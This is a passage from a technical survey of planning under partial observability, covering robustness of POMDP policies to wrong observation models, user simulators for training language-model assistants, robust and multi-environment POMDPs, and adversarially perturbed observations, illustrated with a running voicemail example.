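A *finite-state controller* is a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, and each observation determines the next node, so the controller never computes a belief at run time. The three-question policy for voicemail is a controller with five nodes, three for asking, one for saving and one for deleting.

Kraske and colleagues use controllers because their value is easy to compute. A controller and a POMDP together form a Markov chain over pairs of node and state, so the value follows from a set of linear equations. For the three-question policy, the calculation can start at the last question and work back. With a user who wants "save", the value is −1 at the third question, −5.8 at the second and 1.84 at the first. The value at the second is so low because the system only reaches that question after an error. This method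 gives a controller's exact value under any model, including models the controller wasn't built for, but it doesn't show whether a larger controller would do better.

If nobody can write down the model, a system can learn a policy from experience. In *recurrent reinforcement learning*, a neural network reads each observation, updates a memory vector and picks an action, and training adjusts its weights to raise the total reward. Training a language model with rewards on whole conversations is similar, with the transcript as the memory. The memory may come to work like a belief, but training doesn't require it to, and there is normally no bound on how far the learned policy is from optimal.

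Learning also takes many conversations. The dialogue systems that Young and colleagues review tracked the full belief, but to make the problem smaller they chose actions from a summary of it, typically 5 to 25 features, such as the probability of the most likely goal. Hand-written rules often also shortened the list of actions, at the risk of leaving out the best one. Even so, one learning method in the review needed around 100,000 dialogues. Few companies can find that many people willing to talk to a partly trained system, so developers built simulated users.

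All the guarantees so far compare a policy with the best one for the planner's own model, so they cover only the loss from approximate planning. A policy can also lose reward because that model is wrong or because the simulated users it was trained on don't behave like the people it will serve, and better planning doesn't reduce these losses.

### When the model is wrong

The second loss can be large, as it is for users who answer "don't delete it". The three-question controller loses 12.8 points on average with them. If they again make up one in five of the people who want to keep a message, the controller's value over all users is −1.54, whereas the designers' model predicted +0.37. Saving at once would still earn −0.25, because that policy never uses the recogniser.

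Ross and colleagues give a general bound on this kind of loss. Let $\hat\pi$ be the optimal policy for the approximate model, which the agent also uses to update its belief, and let hats mark that model's quantities. Then at any belief

$$V^{\hat\pi}(b) \;\ge\; V^*(b) - \frac{2\,\lVert R-\hat R\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2\gamma\,\lVert \hat R\rVert_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert P_{s,a}-\hat P_{s,a}\rVert_1$$

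$P_{s,a}$ is the joint probability of the next state and observation, the product of the transition and observation models. The norm in the last term sums the differences in these probabilities. The first penalty is for a wrong reward and is zero when the reward is right. The second has $(1-\gamma)$ squared because a small error occurs at every step and affects all later value.

The proof uses the fact that any fixed plan has nearly the same value in both models if the models are close. The policy $\hat\pi$ may look better than the true optimum because the approximate model overestimates the value of $\hat\pi$, underestimates the value of the optimum, or both. Each error is small, and adding their bounds gives the factor of 2.

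For voicemail the bound is again far too loose to be useful. Suppose the recogniser outputs "delete" for 30% of people who want "save", where the designers assumed 20%. The probabilities differ by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the bound on the loss is 3,040 points, although no two policies in this problem can differ by more than 500. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, the designers would need every recogniser probability to be right to within about 0.0003. When Ross and colleagues changed the transitions in a 16-state maze by 20%, their bounds ranged from 1.56 to 24.96, depending on how they described the error, and the smallest was closest to the loss they measured. The loss grew roughly in proportion to the error, as the bound does, but the bound was too large.

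Errors also matter only in the states the agent visits. A version for a fixed number of steps in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) weights each state's error by how often the policy is expected to visit that state, so a bad estimate for a rare state adds little to the total. According to the paper, the true transition and observation models of a POMDP can't always be recovered from data. Its results are for a setting where they can be, because the learner sees the hidden states afterwards. For a voicemail system, that would mean asking users later what they had wanted.

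Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, separate two situations that Ross and colleagues' bound treats together. In the first, the controller updates its belief with the true model but takes its policy from an approximate one. In the second, it uses the approximate model for both. Their bound for the second situation has an extra term, the expected distance between the agent's belief and the correct one, summed over time. The term is needed because a wrong belief can change the agent's action, as it does for the "don't delete it" users. After two "delete" outputs, the system's belief in "delete" is 0.868, just past the point where the optimal one-message policy deletes. With the correct belief of 0.670, the system would ask again under the same thresholds.

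Demirci and colleagues also show that a useful bound has to measure observation error by the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any event. Weaker measures, which count two sensors as close if their readings are only slightly shifted, don't work. Their results depend on assumptions about how smoothly the system responds to changes, which may be hard to check when the system is a person. Kraske and colleagues instead ask how large an observation error a given policy can tolerate.

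### When the user is simulated

A policy trained on a simulated user is at best optimal for that simulator, which today is usually a language model instructed to play a user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic such simulators are by replacing the simulated customer in a standard customer-service test with 451 real people, keeping the agent and the 165 tasks the same. They then compared 31 simulators with the humans. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course where people would have complained. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. On a 0-to-100 realism index, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of humans scored 92.7 against one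 another.

Testing an assistant on an easy simulated user mostly inflates its score, while training on one can change what the assistant learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulator. One simulator was a language model playing a user. Another was the same model after further training on real people's messages to chatbots. They had 283 people compare the assistants.

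| Assistant trained with | Win rate against the untrained assistant: people | Win rate: benchmark of real requests |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 50.6% ± 4.2 | 55.4% ± 2.7 |
| Model trained on human messages | 58.1% ± 3.8 | 68.4% ± 2.6 |

The first assistant had earned higher rewards with its own simulator during training, and people couldn't tell the difference. Giving the role-playing model a persona and a real opening message raised its benchmark win rate to 61.3%, still short of the second simulator. Building it on a larger model helped little, but the second simulator improved with size. At 32 billion parameters, the assistant trained with it won 75% of comparisons. The advantage was largest in creative writing and editing, and absent in maths and coding, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

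A simulator that is more realistic by Zhou and colleagues' measure doesn't necessarily provide better training, though. They also tested four models built specially to imitate people, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models. One of these, UserLM-8B, was the model for Suh and colleagues' successful simulator. The results may not conflict, because one study used customer service with detailed instructions and the other used open conversation. But they suggest that a developer should measure both how closely a simulator resembles people and what an assistant learns from it, as *MIMESIS* (2026) also recommends. In eight environments, agents trained with its specially built 9-billion-parameter simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user, across all nine user models kept for testing. Those test users were also simulated, so the result shows transfer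 between simulators but not how people would respond.

Information that a user leaves out is especially important for a POMDP agent, because that is what the agent should ask about. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two small models with simulated users who volunteered everything, then tested them with users who withheld some information. Success fell by about 11 points. When the models were trained with a different method, STAGPO, still using users who volunteered everything, they scored up to 9 points higher on the users who withheld information than they did after standard training. However, the simulator withheld information at random, and the researchers didn't test people who are naturally vague. Real people often leave something out because it seems obvious, and an agent could learn to expect that only from real conversations.

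### Whether the agent acts on the values it represents

A planner chooses the action with the highest value by design, but a language model has no such step and may represent the relevant values without choosing accordingly. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Represented but Not Used*, using three open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 billion. In one task the agent crossed a five-by-five grid to a goal but could see only the cells next to it, and in the other it shopped in a simulated web store. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple linear readout of the model's internal activations, to predict which of the available actions was better, and compared its predictions with the model's choices.

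| | Model chose worse action, probe was right | Model chose better action, probe was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2–58.3% of decisions | 0.1–1.8% |
| Web store | 39.8–43.9% | 8.3–12.7% |

The agents often repeated moves that their earlier observations should have ruled out. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went back and forth between the same moves in 81% of its grid runs.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers defined a good action. In the grid, they scored a move by its distance to the goal and treated every unseen cell as free. This ignores the value of looking around, so it can count a move that a POMDP planner might make for information as an error. In the web store, a simple match between the words of the request and the product was already a strong guide, and the probe may have picked up some of that. But the mismatch is too large and too one-sided for either to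 explain it fully. The models are also fairly small, and stronger ones may close more of the gap.

This finding matters for designs such as Chattopadhayay and Halder's, which give the language model an exact belief and let it choose the action. Better information may not be enough if the model doesn't act on values it already represents. Luo and colleagues tried to correct the choice directly. They learned how activations normally change when one action becomes more valuable than another, and applied that change whenever the probe detected a mismatch. This worked better than pushing the activations in the probe's own direction, which had little consistent effect. In the web store, the learned change raised the larger Qwen model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452, out of a possible 1.

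## Measuring and planning for errors in the observation model

Ross and colleagues' bound requires a precision of 0.0003 from the voicemail recogniser. Confirming that precision just for users who want "save" would take nearly seven million labelled answers. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for any POMDP with the same rewards and discount factor. A designer usually has one problem and one policy, and needs to know how wrong the probabilities can be before that policy loses more than the designer will accept.

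Here the sensor differs from the model but does not react to the agent. Researchers still find the worst case by imagining an opponent, called *nature*, that picks the probabilities. This covers every possibility without assuming that the recogniser is hostile.

### The largest acceptable error

Kraske and colleagues call this the policy observation robustness problem. It starts from a finite-state controller $\pi$, the nominal observation function $Z_0$ and the largest acceptable loss $\Delta$, and asks for the largest deviation $\delta$ that never costs more than $\Delta$:

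$$\delta^* = \max\left\{\delta \in [0,1] \;:\; V^{\pi}_{Z_0} - V^{\pi}_{Z'} \le \Delta \ \text{ for every } Z' \in \mathcal{B}(Z_0,\delta)\right\}$$

The set $\mathcal{B}(Z_0,\delta)$ contains every observation function that differs from the nominal model $Z_0$ by at most $\delta$ in each probability and assigns zero probability to outputs that are impossible under $Z_0$.

The three-question voicemail controller is small enough to work through by hand. The worst deviation for a single message makes the recogniser make more mistakes with both kinds of user.

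| Largest change in a probability | Errors with "save" users | Errors with "delete" users | Average reward in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | +0.37 |
| 0.02 | 22% | 32% | −0.01 |
| 0.032 | 23.2% | 33.2% | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 0.10 | 30% | 40% | −1.72 |

Saving at once earns −0.25. If the designers want the controller to do at least as well, they can accept a loss of 0.62 points, which gives $\delta^* = 0.032$. About three extra errors in every hundred answers are enough to remove the advantage of asking questions over saving at once.

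The worst-case value can't rise as $\delta$ grows, because a larger $\delta$ only adds observation functions to the set. A single boundary, $\delta^*$, therefore separates acceptable deviations from unacceptable ones, and the algorithm can find it by *bisection*, testing the middle of the interval and keeping the half that contains the boundary. For voicemail, the tests at 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 fail, 0.03125 passes, and a few more halvings give 0.032. Kraske and colleagues search to a precision of $10^{-7}$, which takes about 24 tests. Almost all the computation goes into the tests, each of which has to find the worst observation function for a given $\delta$.

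### Fixed errors and changing errors

How hard that is depends on whether nature can change the observation errors over time. In the *sticky* variant, nature picks one wrong observation function at the start and keeps it, as when a sensor stays badly calibrated. In the *non-sticky* variant, the deviation may also depend on the history, so the same question to the same user can have different error rates on different turns.

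The error can vary from step to step in the non-sticky variant, so the worst case is at least as bad as in the sticky variant and the tolerated deviation is the same or smaller. The two variants give the same result for the voicemail controller because a wrong output hurts at all three questions, which makes the same error the worst one each time.

A small rover problem shows how fixed and changing observation errors can differ. The rover can take a short corridor that may contain impassable sand, or a longer route that is always safe. Sand is passable if it is large-grained and smooth, or small-grained and angular. The rover measures size first, then texture. Suppose the sand is large and angular, which would trap the rover. If the rover correctly reads "large", misreading the texture as "smooth" would lead it into the sand. If it misreads the size as "small", reading "smooth" would keep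 it out, and the correct reading, "angular", would lead it in. A texture error that changes with the size reading can therefore do more harm than a fixed one, because it can favor the dangerous reading in both cases. For a 10% loss, the policy tolerates a fixed deviation of 0.1078 but a changing one of only 0.1006.

The difference matters more for users who answer "don't delete it". Their habit never changes, but the error it causes is not sticky, because the model leaves out the habit and the error rate therefore depends on the history. Suppose again that one in five of the people who want to keep a message answer this way. On the first question, the recogniser outputs "delete" for 30% of the people who want "save". Those who have produced one "delete" are more likely to have the habit, so the rate among them rises to 43% on the second question. A sticky error of 30% would cut the controller's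 average reward to −1.04, but this mix of users cuts it to −1.54. A designer who checks only sticky errors would underestimate the damage, so the non-sticky variant is the safer test for a system that talks to people.

### Why controller nodes can replace histories

In the non-sticky variant, the number of histories grows without limit as the agent runs, but Kraske and colleagues prove that nature gains nothing by distinguishing histories that lead to the same controller node. A controller's later actions depend only on its node, so two histories that end in the same node and the same true state have the same future, and the same deviation is worst for both. In the Tiger problem, hearing the tiger on the left and then on the right returns the controller to its starting node, as does every longer history in which the readings cancel out.

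The test therefore has to find a worst observation function for each node, which is a finite problem. The algorithm builds a Markov chain over pairs of state and node, with observation probabilities given as intervals that extend $\delta$ on either side of the nominal value. It then runs value iteration, at each step shifting as much probability as the intervals allow towards the nodes with the lowest value.

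A chain that moves straight from one pair to the next multiplies the transition and observation probabilities, so nature could pick a combined probability that no valid observation function produces. Kraske and colleagues therefore split every turn into two moves, one for the state and one for the observation, so that the observation probabilities have to sum to one on their own.

With this construction, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the chain. The sticky variant has no such shortcut, because nature must use the same probabilities at every node that shares an action and so can't choose them separately for each node. Testing the sticky variant is NP-hard, and the known upper bound on the running time is exponential in the number of uncertain probabilities.

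### How much error real policies tolerate

Kraske and colleagues computed policies for standard test problems with SARSOP and measured how much non-sticky deviation each policy tolerates. In the baby problem, a carer decides when to feed a baby whose crying is an unreliable sign of hunger. In RockSample, a robot crosses a grid and collects rocks, using a sensor to judge which are valuable.

| Acceptable loss of value | Tiger | Baby | RockSample, 5-by-5 grid |
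|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.0268 | 0.1413 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.1405 | 0.7063 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 0.2622 | any deviation |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 0.4980 | any deviation |

The Tiger policy is fragile because its value is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose the agent opens a door once one side leads by two readings. If each reading is correct 83.5% of the time instead of 85%, the agent opens the correct door 96.2% of the time instead of 97.0%. Because a mistake is 110 points worse than a success, the average value of an opening falls from 6.7 points to 5.9. After subtracting the penalties for nearly three rounds of listening per opening, the average falls from about 4.0 points to 3.1. In RockSample, by contrast, even the worst possible sensor reduces the policy's value by only 34.8%.

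Kraske and colleagues checked the algorithm by sampling at least 100,000 extreme observation functions for each of the three problems. None lowered the value by more than the algorithm had predicted. Fixed observation functions reached the predicted loss, so the non-sticky answer is not too pessimistic in these problems.

The non-sticky method takes 1.7 seconds for the 5-by-5 RockSample and about 31 minutes for an 8-by-8 version, whose chain has 1.5 million states. The sticky method is far slower, taking two minutes for the 5-by-5 grid and almost three and a half hours for the 7-by-7 grid. It also runs out of memory on a six-step Tiger problem that the non-sticky method solves in about a hundredth of a second. A policy that passes the non-sticky test also passes the sticky test, so a designer can run the non-sticky test first and the sticky test only if the policy fails.

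Three case studies show how a designer could use the answer. In a larger version of the rover problem, where the sensors are right 99% of the time, the policy's loss stays within 20% for deviations of up to 0.2. In simulations, the loss comes mainly from errors that send the rover into an impassable corridor, where it gets stuck. Errors that send it the long way round when the corridor is passable reduce the reward only slightly.

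In a cancer-screening model, a policy decides when to wait, test or treat, using a test that misses 20% of early cancers and gives 5% false alarms. The policy achieves 98.53 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by the patient's health). The worst possible test reduces this by about 48, so a designer who accepts a larger loss places no requirement on the test. Kraske and colleagues say the loss is limited partly because the policy waits at least four times before it tests, which earns reward whatever the test's quality.

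The part-inspection case compares two policies, one designed for a machine that is right 99% of the time and the other for a machine that is right 90.2% of the time. Each lets through about one faulty part in a hundred under its own model. The policy for the less accurate machine nevertheless tolerates much more measurement error, a difference that comparing nominal values would miss. This advantage lasts until the acceptable share of errors nears one half, when a machine of any accuracy is good enough because only half the parts are faulty.

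The method applies a single $\delta$ to every probability, and Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show which probabilities matter most. In the voicemail system, the controller reaches −0.25 after an increase of 0.047 if only the errors with "save" users grow, but after 0.092 if only the errors with "delete" users grow. The designers should therefore spend more of their testing budget on people who want to keep messages. The set also excludes new outputs. If an updated recogniser begins to return "forward", the controller has no rule for it, and the measured tolerance doesn't apply.

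### Planning for the worst model in a set

If the designers find that the recogniser's errors may well exceed the tolerance they measured, they can compute a new policy for the whole range of plausible recognisers. A *robust POMDP* replaces each exact probability with a set of possible values, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value in the worst case those sets allow.

Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, showed how to adapt the usual planning methods. If $\mathcal{P}^a$ is the set of possible transition and observation probabilities for action $a$, the Bellman equation gains a minimum:

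$$V(b) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}^a} \left[ r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P_p(o \mid b,a)\, V(b_{o,p}) \right]$$

Here $b_{o,p}$ is the belief after observation $o$ if the true probabilities are $p$. Osogami proved that $V$ is still a convex function of the belief, provided that each set is convex (such as a range of values, but not a list of separate values). A planner can therefore still approximate $V$ from below with α-vectors, and a point-based planner works much as before. When linear inequalities describe the sets, each update is a linear program. In a test problem where the agent has to find out which of two places is heaven and which hell, the robust planner found a policy in 24 seconds.

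To update its belief with Bayes' rule, the agent needs the observation probabilities, which it no longer knows. Osogami's agent uses the ones that produced the minimum. If those are error rates of 30% and 40% in the voicemail system, one "delete" output lowers the belief in "save" from 0.65 to 0.481, compared with 0.347 under the nominal model. The agent becomes slower to trust its observations, which seems right. But its belief is now calculated for the worst case, so it can't be expected to match how often each state actually occurs.

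Robust planning can also change what the agent does, and planning for too wide a range of error rates can stop it from asking questions at all. Suppose the voicemail designers know only that each error rate could be up to 10 percentage points higher than they assumed. At the worst rates in that range, no sequence of questions is useful enough to offset its penalties, so the best robust policy for a single message is to save it at once. This guarantees a value of −0.25, compared with −1.72 in the worst case for the three-question controller. If the original model was right, however, saving at once still yields −0.25, while the best policy would have yielded +0.55. If the rates could be at most 2 points higher, the three-question controller's worst case is −0.01, so the system should keep asking.

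### Whether nature chooses once or at every step

In Osogami's equation, nature picks new probabilities at every step. In *robust MDPs*, where the agent sees the state, this usually gives the same value as fixing the probabilities in advance, because nature's choices for different states and actions are independent. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two values can differ when the state is hidden. In its small example, the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if nature chooses once and 65½ if it may change its choice. An agent that sees the state needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by varying its choices. When the state is hidden, the agent acts on its history, and nature can exploit that.

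They illustrate the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes it drift with an unknown but constant probability, so nature should choose that probability once. Wind changes from hour to hour, so nature should be free to choose again. Some cases fall in between, such as a town that tries out several positions for the monitors that detect drones in a no-fly zone, then leaves them in place. Kraske and colleagues took the term "sticky" from this paper, which calls a choice sticky if nature has to keep it.

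It also matters whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. In another of their examples, the guaranteed reward is 150 if nature has to choose first and 30 if it can choose after the agent acts. When a recogniser's error rate drifts with the weather or the telephone line, it doesn't respond to the system's action, so a model that lets nature choose second may be needlessly pessimistic. Bovy and colleagues point out that earlier planning algorithms made different unstated assumptions about these matters, so two papers on "robust POMDPs" may be solving different problems.

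They also show that every robust POMDP is a two-player game in which neither player necessarily sees the whole state. They use this to prove that an optimal robust policy exists when the number of steps is finite. Whether one always exists for discounted problems with infinitely many steps is still an open question. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) uses the same approach for goals defined over infinite runs, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often.

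### Robust policies with limited memory

Robust value iteration scales poorly, so some researchers search for good finite-state controllers instead. In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) compute a controller for one model from the set, find a model in the set that is especially bad for that controller, and repeat the process with that model. To build each controller, they train a recurrent neural network to imitate a fast approximate policy for the current model, then group the network's memory states into a small number of nodes. The algorithm can exactly bound the controller's worst-case performance, which would be impossible for the network itself. Simulations can't provide such a bound because nobody knows which model to simulate.

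On an aircraft collision-avoidance task where a pilot's probability of responding could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the new method's typical controller had a worst-case cost of 103.3, against 116.0 for an earlier method based on convex optimisation. The new method also did better on two of three grid-world tasks, but much worse on the third, at 56.2 against 31.6. That task requires the agent to gather information, and the network had learned from QMDP, which is weak at this. Better robustness did not make up for that weakness. Training on models drawn at random from the set, a common practice in robotics, was unreliable. On one of the tasks, though, policies that ignored the uncertainty did just as well.

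### A short list of possible models

Sometimes it is uncertain which of a few complete models is correct. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an endangered bird that feral cats hunt. One expert thinks controlling the cats works best when birds are plentiful, and another thinks it works best when they are scarce. A third agrees with the first about the cats but thinks observers more often mistake a medium population for a high one. A *multi-environment POMDP* contains all three models, and the agent needs one policy that performs as well as possible under whichever model is worst for that policy. The true model stays the same throughout.

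The solution method adds the identity of the true model to the hidden state. The earlier remedy for users who say "don't delete it" does the same, but it requires someone to supply a starting probability for each kind of user. This method instead plans for the starting probabilities that are worst for the agent. Its algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current starting belief and finding a starting belief that is worse for the agent.

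When the model is uncertain, the policy with the best worst-case result may have to act at random. Suppose there are two possible models and two actions. The first action earns 1 point in the first model and loses 1 point in the second, and the second action does the reverse. Always choosing the same action guarantees only −1, while choosing by coin toss guarantees an average of 0. A single known POMDP never requires random actions.

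The researchers tested the method on RockSample problems in which the agent knows how many rocks are good but not which ones. They also solved each possible model separately and recorded what happened when an agent planned for the wrong one.

| 3-by-3 grid | Best reward if the model is known | Reward the robust policy guarantees | Reward after planning for the wrong model | Computing time against solving each model |
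|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good rock of 2 | 16.3–17.7 | 15.6 | −1.4 to −0.8 | 2 times |
| 1 good rock of 3 | 15.9–17.6 | 14.2 | −0.9 to −0.4 | 18 times |
| 1 good rock of 4 | 17.2–18.1 | 14.4 | −1.4 to −0.5 | 65 times |
| 2 good rocks of 3 | 23.8–26.2 | 22.6 | 5.7–9.1 | 5 times |

With four rocks, the robust policy gives up at most 16–20% of what an agent with the right model would earn, and it avoids the near-total loss that comes with a wrong model. But this benchmark favours robustness, because the models differ in which rocks are good and the agent has a working sensor to find that out. A robust policy can't recover in the same way when the sensor itself is in doubt. The voicemail system with a 10-point range of error rates is closer to that situation, and there robustness eliminated the whole benefit of asking.

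Computing time grows steeply with the number of models, so the method works best with only a handful. In the randomly generated bird problems, disagreement about observations was usually easier to handle than disagreement about transitions. For one set of five experts, the method took about three minutes when they disagreed only about observations, and didn't finish within an hour when they disagreed only about transitions. According to a later paper, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), planning for a finite list of models over a fixed number of steps stays in PSPACE even in the worst case, as it does for a single model.

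### When to measure and when to plan again

Measuring makes sense when a policy already exists and nobody has a reliable range for the sensor's error. One of Kraske and colleagues' examples is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its designers computed the policy with QMDP and an approximate observation function, and they have to validate it under real operating conditions.

Designers can also use the tolerance to work out how much data they need. Confirming the voicemail recogniser's error rates to within 0.032, with 95% confidence, takes about 600 labelled answers from people who want "save" and 800 from people who want "delete", which a company could collect in a week. For the Tiger policy, confirming the listening accuracy to within 0.0149 takes about 2,200 labelled readings, and to within 0.0031 about 51,000. If that many are needed, it may be cheaper to buy a better sensor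 or accept a larger loss.

If the data show that the errors stay within the tolerance, the designers can keep the nominal policy and give up no performance for robustness. If the plausible errors extend beyond it, they should plan again and can use the same data to define the uncertainty set. Starting with a robust policy and a guessed set is risky because a set that is too small gives a guarantee that doesn't cover the real sensor, and one that is too large makes the agent stop relying on its observations. The measurement method accepts any finite-state controller, so the designers can also apply it to the new one and see how far outside the set it still works.

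## Planning when an adversary chooses the observations

Suppose a voicemail user wants to keep a message and says "save" every time the system asks, but someone on the telephone line replaces each answer with "delete". The system's belief in "save" falls from 0.65 to 0.347 after the first question and to 0.132 after the second. The optimal one-message policy stops asking below about 0.14, so the system deletes the message. The two questions and the wrong deletion add up to −22 points. The belief update and the policy worked as designed, and the only fault was that the observation function left out the person on the line.

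The designers could include that person in the observation function. Suppose they assume a 25% chance that any answer arrives as "delete", whatever the user said. A user who wants "save" then produces "delete" with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.40, and a user who wants "delete" produces it with probability 0.775. Each "delete" output is now weaker evidence. Successive "delete" outputs lower the belief in "save" to 0.489, 0.331, 0.203 and 0.116, so the system needs four of them instead of two. "Save" outputs are as strong evidence as before, because this forger never writes "save".

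The new model only delays the mistake when someone forges every answer. The system asks four questions, then deletes the message anyway and ends with −24. Even if the forger does replace just one answer in four, the questions are no longer worth asking, because under the new model the best plan that begins with a question is worth about −0.6 on average, while saving at once is worth −0.25.

The 25% is also a guess about a person who can change tactics. The tolerance calculations let nature shift each probability only slightly, but a real adversary can make larger changes. Someone who knows the system's policy can choose every output to exploit it, and no fixed error rate describes that behaviour.

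### The worst case for a fixed policy

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard form, the *state-adversarial MDP*. Without the adversary, the agent would see the true state $s$. The adversary sees $s$ and shows the agent a substitute $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$ of permitted states. The agent acts on $\hat s$, but the reward and the next state still depend on $s$. Usually $B(s)$ holds states close to $s$, such as the positions within a satellite receiver's margin of error. The adversary picks the observation itself, whereas in a robust POMDP nature chooses probabilities.

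If the agent's policy $\pi$ is fixed, its value under the worst adversary satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right]$$

The false state $\hat s$ affects only the choice of action. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeated updates with this equation converge to the worst-case value. Their proof treats a fixed agent as part of the adversary's environment. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the observations it shows and its reward is the agent's loss. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the adversary never needs to randomise.

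The same backward calculation works for the three-question voicemail controller if the adversary also knows which question the system has reached. If the user wants "save", a forged "delete" at the third question gives a total of −21 from that point. At the second question, a forged "delete" causes immediate deletion and also gives −21, but a truthful "save" leads to a third question, where the adversary can lie, for a total of −22. The worst sequence is therefore "delete", "save", "delete", with a total of −23. For a user who wants "delete", the worst total is −13. Weighted by how common the two users are, the controller's value falls from +0.37 to −19.5. A greedy attacker, which looks only one step ahead, would miss the truthful answer at the second question, so researchers test defences against both greedy adversaries and ones that plan.

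### Why a random policy can be better

Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example to show that the best policy under attack can be very different from the best policy without an attack. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next, and moving from the third state leads back to the first. Moving earns 1 point in the first state, and staying earns 1 point in the other two. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other.

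| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 (no adversary) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy with the adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Stay or move by coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

If a deterministic policy stays in some states and moves in others, the adversary can choose observations that trigger the wrong action every time. A policy that tosses a coin in every state behaves the same way whatever it observes, so the adversary has no influence over it. From the first state, the coin toss does better than all eight deterministic policies, although "always stay" does better than the coin toss from the other two states. No deterministic policy is therefore at least as good as the coin toss from every state, whereas an ordinary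 MDP always has a deterministic policy that is.

Allowing random policies doesn't produce a single best one either. In the example, raising the probability of staying from 0.5 to 0.9 helps from every state. Raising it further to 0.95 gives 59, 70 and 65 from the three states, which is worse from the first and better from the other two. Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no policy based only on the current observation that is best from every state, so a designer may have to decide which starting states matter most.

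They also bounded the damage that an adversary can do:

$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \; \max_{s,\; \hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy gives to any set of actions in the true state and in the false one. For the coin toss, both this difference and the loss are zero. The bound is nearly useless as a numerical estimate of the loss. In the three-state example, the factor multiplying $D_{TV}$ is about 19,800, while no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if no false observation can change an action's probability by more than half a percentage point. The bound was useful in practice for suggesting a way to train agents.

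### What memory adds

All of these results concern agents that act only on the latest observation. In the three-state example, an agent that knows it starts in the first state can move once and then stay forever. It earns 100 without using any observations, because it remembers that it moved and the transitions are deterministic.

In a second paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explained why memory helps. If the adversary's behaviour is fixed, the probability that it shows $\hat s$ in state $s$ is an observation function, and the agent faces a POMDP. They tested this in a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the adversary could report any neighbouring cell in place of the true one. When the agent followed the policy that is optimal without an adversary, the best adversary sent it into a trap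 repeatedly, with no limit to the loss. The researchers then gave the POMDP for this adversary to SARSOP, the point-based planner, which produced an eight-node finite-state controller that reached the goal with nearly perfect reward.

The optimal voicemail policy has the same weakness as the first grid policy. An adversary that chooses the observations can keep the belief in "save" between 0.14 and 0.75 indefinitely, so the system keeps asking and loses 1 point per question. A designer who knew the adversary's rule could plan for it, as in the SARSOP example. But the SARSOP controller is optimal only against the adversary it was computed for, and a new adversary could study the controller and respond.

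A better target is an approximate equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can gain much by changing only its own. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) gives the first algorithm for computing one when policies may depend on past observations. According to the paper, an agent with memory can earn more reward than any memoryless agent because it can detect and exploit patterns in what the adversary shows it.

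Remembering past observations doesn't help when the adversary's reports don't depend on the true state. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) gives a two-state game in which the adversary always reports the first state, so a full record of the reports is no more useful than the latest one. The same is true of the voicemail forger who always writes "delete". Memory is more useful against occasional lies. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a policy that reads a whole sequence limits the effect of one false observation. In the voicemail system, a single wrong "delete" leads the agent to ask two extra questions, while two in a row make it lose the message.

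### Defences from 2020 to 2024

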